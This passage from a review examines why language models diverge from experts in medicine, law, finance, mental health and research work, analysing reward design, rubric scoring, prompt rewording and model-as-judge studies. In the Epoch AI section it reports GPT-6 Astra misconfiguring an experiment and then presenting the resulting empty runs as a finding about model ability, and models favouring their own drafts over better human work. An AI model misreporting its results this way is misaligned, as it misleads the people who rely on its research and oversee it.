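Proficiency ranges from 0 to 1, and the penalty for a violation, λ, is at least 1 + β. With α = 0.1, β = 0.2 and λ = 1.2, a plain reply to the daughter with a proficiency of 0.7 and no violations scores 0.7. A reply with perfect proficiency and two bonuses scores 1.2, but if it also tells her that her father is certainly safe, the penalty reduces its score to 0. If the penalty were only 0.2, the dangerous reply would score 1.0, higher than the plain one.

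Doctors helped write the rubrics by correcting samples of a model's drafts, and the corrected samples then served as examples for the next batch. In one case, a user asked for an answer "if you are a doctor", and the draft rubric ruled out a good reply because it disclosed that it came from an AI. The doctors changed the rubric to reward a professional tone and allow the disclosure.

Geng and colleagues report that training Qwen3-8B this way improved its overall accuracy by 22.3 per cent and its safety by 21.7 per cent. However, these figures match the gaps between untrained Qwen3-8B and the team's reward model in a test of picking the better of two answers. Untrained Qwen3-8B picked the better answer 64.3 per cent of the time overall and 65.64 per cent on safety, compared with 86.55 and 87.39 per cent for the reward model. The reported gains therefore seem to measure an improvement in judging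 answers rather than in the chatbot's own writing.

Another comparison, meant to cover the trained chatbot, gives a safety score of 90.3 with the separate safety veto and 81.5 when the reward blended everything into a single number. But it leaves out the untrained model, and the full method's scores for proficiency, bonuses and safety are identical to those reported elsewhere for the reward model. The study is reasonable evidence for the veto, but weak evidence of how much expert feedback improves a model's answers.

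### Matching the records of an infertility clinic

Both rubric projects relied mostly on models to mark the results. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) instead asked specialists to compare answers from two versions of one model. They used 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China, and set aside 821 of them for testing. For each patient, the model had to explain its reasoning and then give the type of infertility, a diagnosis, a treatment, a regimen for stimulating the ovaries and a starting hormone dose.

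All the versions came from OpenBioLLM 8B, a medical model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught it to imitate the decisions in the records, along with reasoning that ChatGPT-4o had written to fit them. The team then tried three ways to improve the SFT version: direct preference optimization (DPO), GRPO, and a prompt that included treatment guidelines but left the weights unchanged.

GRPO's reward measured agreement with four of the recorded decisions:

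reward = 0.2 × type + 0.3 × treatment + 0.3 × regimen + 0.2 × dose

Each decision scored 1 if it matched the record and 0 otherwise, except that the dose scored 1 if it was within 25 units of the recorded dose and 0.5 if it was within 50. An answer with the right type and treatment, the wrong regimen and a dose 40 units off would earn 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6. The quality of its reasoning did not affect the score.

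| Agreement with the record | SFT | Guidelines in prompt | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of infertility | 92.6% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| Treatment | 73.8% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| Stimulation regimen | 63.7% | 59.4% | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| Average of the three | 76.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| Average error in dose (units) | 43.9 | 48.4 | 45.1 | 44.9 |

GRPO had the highest average, but it led SFT by less than half a point and did slightly worse on the regimen and the dose. Its 2.7-point gain on treatment was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.118). For comparison, recommending standard IVF to everyone would have matched the recorded treatment in 59 per cent of the test cases.

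Two specialists in reproductive medicine then compared the SFT answer, the GRPO answer and the plan from the patient's chart in 100 cases, without knowing which was which. They picked SFT as the best in 51.2 per cent of cases, GRPO in 26.2 per cent and the charted plan in 22.6 per cent. On a scale from 1 to 5, they also rated SFT slightly higher for reasoning (4.17 against 4.08) and for the feasibility of the treatment (4.21 against 4.09).

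Neither difference in ratings was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.06). The two specialists, who were also co-authors, gave the same rating only 41 per cent of the time, and their weighted kappa was 0.05. Kappa was low partly because most ratings were 4, which made chance agreement high, but measures designed for this situation still reached only about 0.3.

The choice of the best answer appears to favour SFT more decisively, but this depends heavily on one specialist, who preferred it to GRPO in 77.5 per cent of cases. The other preferred it in 54 per cent, which is close to an even split. The published margin of error was calculated as if their choices were 200 independent judgements, although both reviewed the same 100 cases. Liu and colleagues call the clinical findings exploratory.

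### Why matching the record did not satisfy the reviewers

The specialists chose the charted plan least often, even though it is the record itself and so agrees with it perfectly. The plan's presentation explains only part of this. The models' answers tended to be more complete, but all three answers included reasoning in a similar style, because ChatGPT-4o had written a rationale for each charted plan, which the specialists then edited.

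The specialists also seemed to pay little attention to whether individual decisions matched the chart. They gave SFT's plans an average of 4.23 for feasibility when the dose was exactly right and 4.19 when it was wrong. Liu and colleagues think the specialists judged whether the plan made sense as a whole. Several regimens may be acceptable for the same patient, and the hospital's choice can reflect local habits or the drugs in stock. A model that learns to predict such choices would score higher against the chart without making plans that another specialist finds more sensible.

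GRPO may also have damaged the reasoning. The algorithm makes every part of a successful answer more probable, including any weak argument that came before the right decisions. Liu and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. GRPO's reasoning was not worse in every respect, since its answers contained slightly fewer unsupported statements, with 15 per cent flagged compared with 18.5 per cent for SFT.

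If the specialists' preference for SFT is real, the later GRPO training must explain it rather than pretraining, because the GRPO version started from the SFT one. The reward is not necessarily responsible, because the mix of patients also changed. The team selected the 1,678 GRPO training examples to include many difficult and rare cases.

### Medical ethics without retraining

Sometimes changing the question is enough to change the answer. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, wrote 44 yes-or-no cases about patients' right to decide for themselves. In one, a 79-year-old man with chest pain refuses treatment, and the question is whether the ambulance crew should take him to hospital anyway. Five physicians, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 70B answered the cases.

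The physicians agreed well with one another (kappa 0.77), and so did the models (0.73). But the models agreed poorly with the physicians' majority view. The team then reworked the prompts, and agreement rose sharply:

| Model | Cases matching the physicians, before | After | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 of 44 | 39 of 44 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 of 44 | 38 of 44 | 0 | 0.73 |
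| Llama 3.1 70B | 26 of 44 | 40 of 44 | 0.14 | 0.82 |

The researchers changed only the prompts and did no fine-tuning. Anything the new answers required was therefore either already in the models' weights or in the new wording. One case shows how much the wording could contribute. A teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs non-urgent surgery. Gemini's answer to "Can the surgeon proceed with the surgery?" was yes, on the grounds that the operation was in her interest. When the researchers changed the question to whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", Gemini's answer was no, because her parents had to consent.

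Gemini had evidently learned the rule about children and consent. It may have treated the original question as one about whether the operation was medically appropriate, which is reasonable. The new wording removed the ambiguity but also pointed to the issue the case was meant to test, and a doctor who overlooked consent would not think to word the question that way.

The final kappas also exaggerate the improvement, because Mugu and colleagues reworked the prompts on the same 44 cases until agreement stopped rising. GPT-4o disagreed with the physicians on 17 cases at the start. Suppose each new wording had a 30 per cent chance of flipping the model's answer for reasons unrelated to ethics. If the researchers tried five wordings for each case and kept any that produced the physicians' answer, about 14 of the 17 would come to agree by chance. The prompts would have to be tested on new cases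 to measure how much of the gain was real.

In *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics*, Jin, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check answers on six points, such as whether an answer breaks a rule, cites relevant norms or shows empathy. They then fine-tuned a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights on those answers from a much larger model that had passed all six checks. After five rounds, the smaller model's combined ethics score had risen from 0.23 to 0.94, above the larger model's 0.81.

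The small model's factual knowledge improved much less. Its accuracy on questions about drug safety rose from 34.7 to 52.8 per cent, while a version that could look up reference material reached 82.4 per cent. Fine-tuning taught the model to write the kind of answer the scoring rewarded, but it still lacked many of the facts. The six people who labelled the examples also had limited expertise, as they were undergraduates with some training in medicine and ethics.

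### What a successful repair implies about the cause

When feedback or a new prompt quickly improves an answer, the original failure is less likely to have come from missing knowledge. This applies to many of ClinAlign's gains and to Gemini's answer about the broken elbow, but not to the small DeepSeek model's errors on drug safety, where access to the right text helped far more than fine-tuning did.

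Fixing a fault with expert feedback does not show that earlier fine-tuning caused it. In the invented example, model Y advised the daughter to wait because its base model strongly favoured that answer, and ordinary feedback raised its rate of urgent advice only to 14 per cent. If experts doubled the reward for "see a doctor today" from 2 to 4, the rate would rise to 90 per cent, even though the fault came from pretraining.

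Lyu and colleagues had both physicians' and users' choices for their 7,034 pairs, so they could have compared the effects of expert and ordinary feedback, but they did not train a model on the users' choices. That comparison would still not have shown the effects of the feedback already used to fine-tune their starting models.

### The cost of expert labels

ClinAlign's 111 physicians worked a total of 632 hours at $24 an hour and earned $15,173. That is about $2.16 and five and a half minutes per example. If that time covers the three choices between answers, the rubric review and the second physician's check, each step took about a minute. ProMedical's doctors spent around 30 minutes on each test-set example and received $4 for it. At that pace, ClinAlign's examples would have taken about 3,500 hours and cost about $84,000 at ClinAlign's hourly rate.

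Even well-funded developers would struggle to find enough specialists for larger datasets. ProMedical's training set has about 50,000 questions, and one doctor spending half an hour on each would need more than 12 years of full-time work. Developers therefore let models draft most of the material and ask doctors to check some of it. This saves money, but "expert feedback" then often includes a good deal of another model's judgement. In the infertility study, ChatGPT-4o translated the patients' histories and wrote the reasoning that the SFT version learned to imitate.

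Testing a model requires far fewer expert hours than training it. The most direct way to tell better judgement from a better fit to the rubric would be to have clinicians compare the model's answers from before and after training, without using the rubric. Neither ClinAlign nor *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this. At half an hour each and $24 an hour, 300 such comparisons would cost $3,600, about a quarter of what ClinAlign spent on its labels.

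## Do the explanations hold in law, finance and mental health care?

Most experiments on why models diverge from experts use medical questions, and their results may not carry over to other professions. Courts publish many of their judgments with reasons, while conversations between therapists and clients stay private. If models diverged from experts only because too little expert reasoning is public, they should agree with experts more in law than in therapy. This prediction is an inference, and the available studies of these fields were not designed to test it.

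### A war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment, as had law students. The case concerned an international war crimes conviction. Its four versions differed in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent (earlier rulings on the same point of law).

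Combining the two factors in this way separates their effects, as in cross-tuning. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but how sympathetically the defendant was portrayed did not. The students showed the same pattern, whereas the judges responded to the portrayal but not detectably to precedent. Posner and Saran tried rewording the prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but this didn't work.

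GPT-4o therefore diverged from the judges' actual decisions by following legal doctrine more closely than they did. According to a *Washington Post* article excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the result can be read as evidence of the judges' fallibility or of their wisdom. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of their work, Posner and Saran conclude that AI should support human judges rather than replicate them.

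A lack of legal knowledge doesn't explain this mismatch well, since GPT-4o responded to precedent more than the judges did. But a model trained on public legal text may learn how judges justify their decisions without learning everything that influences them. A judge who feels sorry for a defendant, for example, is unlikely to give that as a reason in the judgment. Law students, who also learn mainly from written law, decided the case as GPT-4o did.

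Fine-tuning could produce the same result. Developers train models to follow stated rules and treat people even-handedly, which might suppress any response to sympathy in the base model. Posner and Saran's comparison does not include a base model, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

The experiment also had only 31 judges, about 15 in each half. A difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of up to about 35 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of precedent on the judges. The result comes from a single case, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

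### Gambles and forecasts

Finance has a clearer standard, because economic theory defines a rational answer to many questions about risk and probability. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 classic psychology questions to 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. From each company they tested an older model and two newer ones, one large and one small.

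Six questions were about preferences, such as how much risk to accept, and the other ten were about beliefs, such as how likely something is given the evidence. The researchers classed an answer as rational if it followed from standard economic theory, human-like if it matched the irrational answer that most people give, and neither if it did not fit either description.

One of the preference questions has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. In total, both parts offer a choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first part and gamble in the second. That combination is inconsistent under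 expected utility theory, where an option's value depends on its final outcomes.

Newer and larger models gave more human-like answers about preferences but more rational answers about beliefs. Bini and colleagues illustrate the two trends with Claude and Gemini:

| | Older model | Newer, small | Newer, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: human-like answers to 6 preference questions | 1 | 3 | 4 |
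| Gemini: rational answers to 10 belief questions | 2 | 5 | 10 |

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus also gave mostly rational answers about beliefs, while Meta's Llama gave more human-like ones.

The questions are famous, so the models may have met them in pretraining, along with discussions of the right answers. Bini and colleagues therefore added two tasks from recent economics experiments. In one, a model saw 40 values of a quantity that changes over time and forecast the next two. Each value depended on the one before:

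next value = constant + ρ × current value + random noise

The number ρ measures persistence. Suppose the constant is 0, the current value is 10 and ρ is 0.5. The best forecasts for the next two periods are then 5 and 2.5. A forecaster who thinks ρ is 0.8 would predict 8 and 6.4, expecting the high value to last too long. People tend to make this error, and so did the smaller models, while the larger models came close to the true persistence.

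In the other task, the models decided how much to invest based on share price charts. The larger models' investments depended more on how visually striking a chart was, as people's investments do. The split between beliefs and preferences therefore also appeared in less familiar tasks, although only six of the 12 models could read charts.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that the two trends have different causes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may make preferences more human-like, because raters reward answers that match their own tastes. More training data and greater capacity may make beliefs more accurate, because questions about beliefs have right answers that a model can learn.

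This division is plausible, but the results do not test it. Larger models also learn more from pretraining text about how people choose, which could make their preferences human-like without any feedback. The cross-tuning experiment by Itzhak and colleagues gives the conjecture mixed support. Loss aversion varied with the fine-tuning data, but the framing effect, which the two-part question also involves, varied with the base model.

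When Bini and colleagues told the models to think as a rational investor who uses expected utility, the answers to both kinds of question became modestly more rational. Versions of this prompt that added more useful information did not reduce the biases. The models presumably knew what expected utility was, so in this case knowing the concept and being told to use it were not enough to remove the biases.

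The study compared models with economic theory and with ordinary people, not with financial professionals. An adviser whose client could not bear a loss might well recommend the certain $500, so a human-like answer does not always depart from expert judgement. The models are also old, because Bini and colleagues chose from those available when the project began in 2023.

### Dietitians and psychologists against a model judge

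Private text should matter most in mental health care. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could replace experts as a judge of answers about mental health and dietetics. They wrote 25 requests for advice in each field and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer them. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each request in their field and explained why. GPT-4 did the same, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to act as an expert. Ten lay people per field also chose the answers they thought were better.

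| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, and lay people | 76% | 76% |

Random choices would produce agreement half the time, so GPT-4 with its ordinary instructions did only 10 to 14 percentage points better than chance. Disagreement among the experts explains some of the shortfall but probably not all of it. If errors are independent, as assumed earlier, the dietetics figures imply that each dietitian is right about 85 per cent of the time and GPT-4 about 70 per cent.

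The figures are less precise than they look. The GPT-4 percentages are all multiples of four, as they would be if each of 25 requests had been compared once. In that case, having GPT-4 act as an expert changed the result on one request in each field. Szymanski and colleagues report a highly significant difference between experts and lay people, but a difference between 20 and 16 matches out of 25 could easily arise by chance. Because everyone judged the same 25 requests, a test that counted each participant's choice separately would overstate the certainty of the difference.

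The written explanations are more informative about why the judgements differed. Experts rejected answers they considered wrong or harmful, often for faults that GPT-4 did not mention. One dietitian said an answer should have warned a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had from a few vague symptoms. The psychologist compared this to "Dr. Google", where patients arrive with a rigid view of themselves that may be wrong.

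GPT-4 and the experts also judged clarity differently. GPT-4 tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts often wanted shorter answers in plain language. One psychologist preferred a short answer because a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder might worry about every extra symptom on a longer list. But the experts chose detailed answers when the detail taught the client something useful, such as why a particular food lowers cholesterol. Both GPT-4 and the experts favoured answers that referred people to a professional.

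Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 agreed more with lay people than with experts because lay people supply most of the feedback used in fine-tuning. Such feedback could teach a model to prefer detailed answers. But GPT-4 and lay people could also agree because neither noticed the errors that the experts saw. If both missed a dangerous claim about diabetes, both would judge the answer by its style, whatever feedback GPT-4 had received in training. Comparing GPT-4 with its base model, or asking it directly about each faulty claim, would help separate these explanations.

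### Research work at Epoch AI

The studies of law, finance and advice used models from 2024 or earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested much newer ones on work in which its own staff are the experts. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that an October 2026 test had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help.

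Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. Epoch had already dropped one simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

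Two of the failures help narrow down the causes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. Astra very probably had the knowledge to recognise that runs cut off by its own settings reveal little about ability, so more pretraining text on research methods seems unlikely to fix this. Researchers could test whether Astra can recognise the flaw by asking it to find it in a written description of the same experiment.

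In the other case, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. A pretraining corpus might lack knowledge of a house style, but the model was given examples here, so either it could not work out the standard from them or it worked out the standard and did not apply it.

Newer models did not close the gap. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached contractor level in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

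The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This affects training as well as testing, because developers often use models to mark answers and label preferences. If a model chooses its own draft over an expert's, training on that choice makes the expert's kind of answer less likely. More capable models may have the same problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own work and sometimes more so.

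### Comparing the fields

These results suggest that missing text is not the whole cause. Law has an unusually large public record of expert reasoning, yet GPT-4o and the judges responded to different features of the same case. At Epoch, models failed on tasks for which they had examples and instructions. In finance, larger models were more rational about beliefs but further from the theory on preferences, even though textbooks explain both.

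But the fields cannot be ranked by the size of the gap, because the studies measured different things. Posner and Saran measured which facts changed a decision, Bini and colleagues counted rational answers, and Szymanski and colleagues measured agreement on which of two texts was better. Even identical percentages can mean different things. An MIT study described by Fortune (2026) found that AI work was good enough to use without edits in about 65 per cent of tasks in late 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 65 per cent at Epoch, but that was an average over criteria, and it did not reach the employee standard on any task. Results also depend on the standard used. In the MIT study, the chance that graders would call the work superior never exceeded 50 per cent at any task length.

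The models also come from different generations, so a contrast between GPT-4o's legal decisions and Fable 5.2's research could reflect two years of progress as much as any difference between law and research. The studies use different human standards too. One uses federal judges, another uses ordinary people and economic theory, and a third uses a single employer.

Szymanski and colleagues' study avoids most of these problems because it used the same models and method in two fields. When judging which answer was more accurate, GPT-4 agreed with psychologists 80 per cent of the time and with dietitians 56 per cent. We would expect the reverse if private therapy records are mostly missing from training data. The researchers suggest that mental health has well-organised public research and teaching material, while public advice on diet is full of fads and contradictions. If so, false or conflicting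 text could do more harm than missing text. However, each figure seems to be based on only about ten questions, and when judging which answer was better overall, GPT-4 agreed slightly more with the dietitians than with the psychologists.

A comparison within one profession would be a better test. The same lawyers and the same model could judge pairs of answers to two kinds of question: those that courts have settled in published opinions, and those that lawyers usually handle in private, such as how much to accept in a confidential settlement. If missing text matters, the model's agreement with the lawyers should fall further below the lawyers' agreement with one another on the private questions than on the published ones. Testing the base model too would show whether this shortfall existed before fine-tuning.
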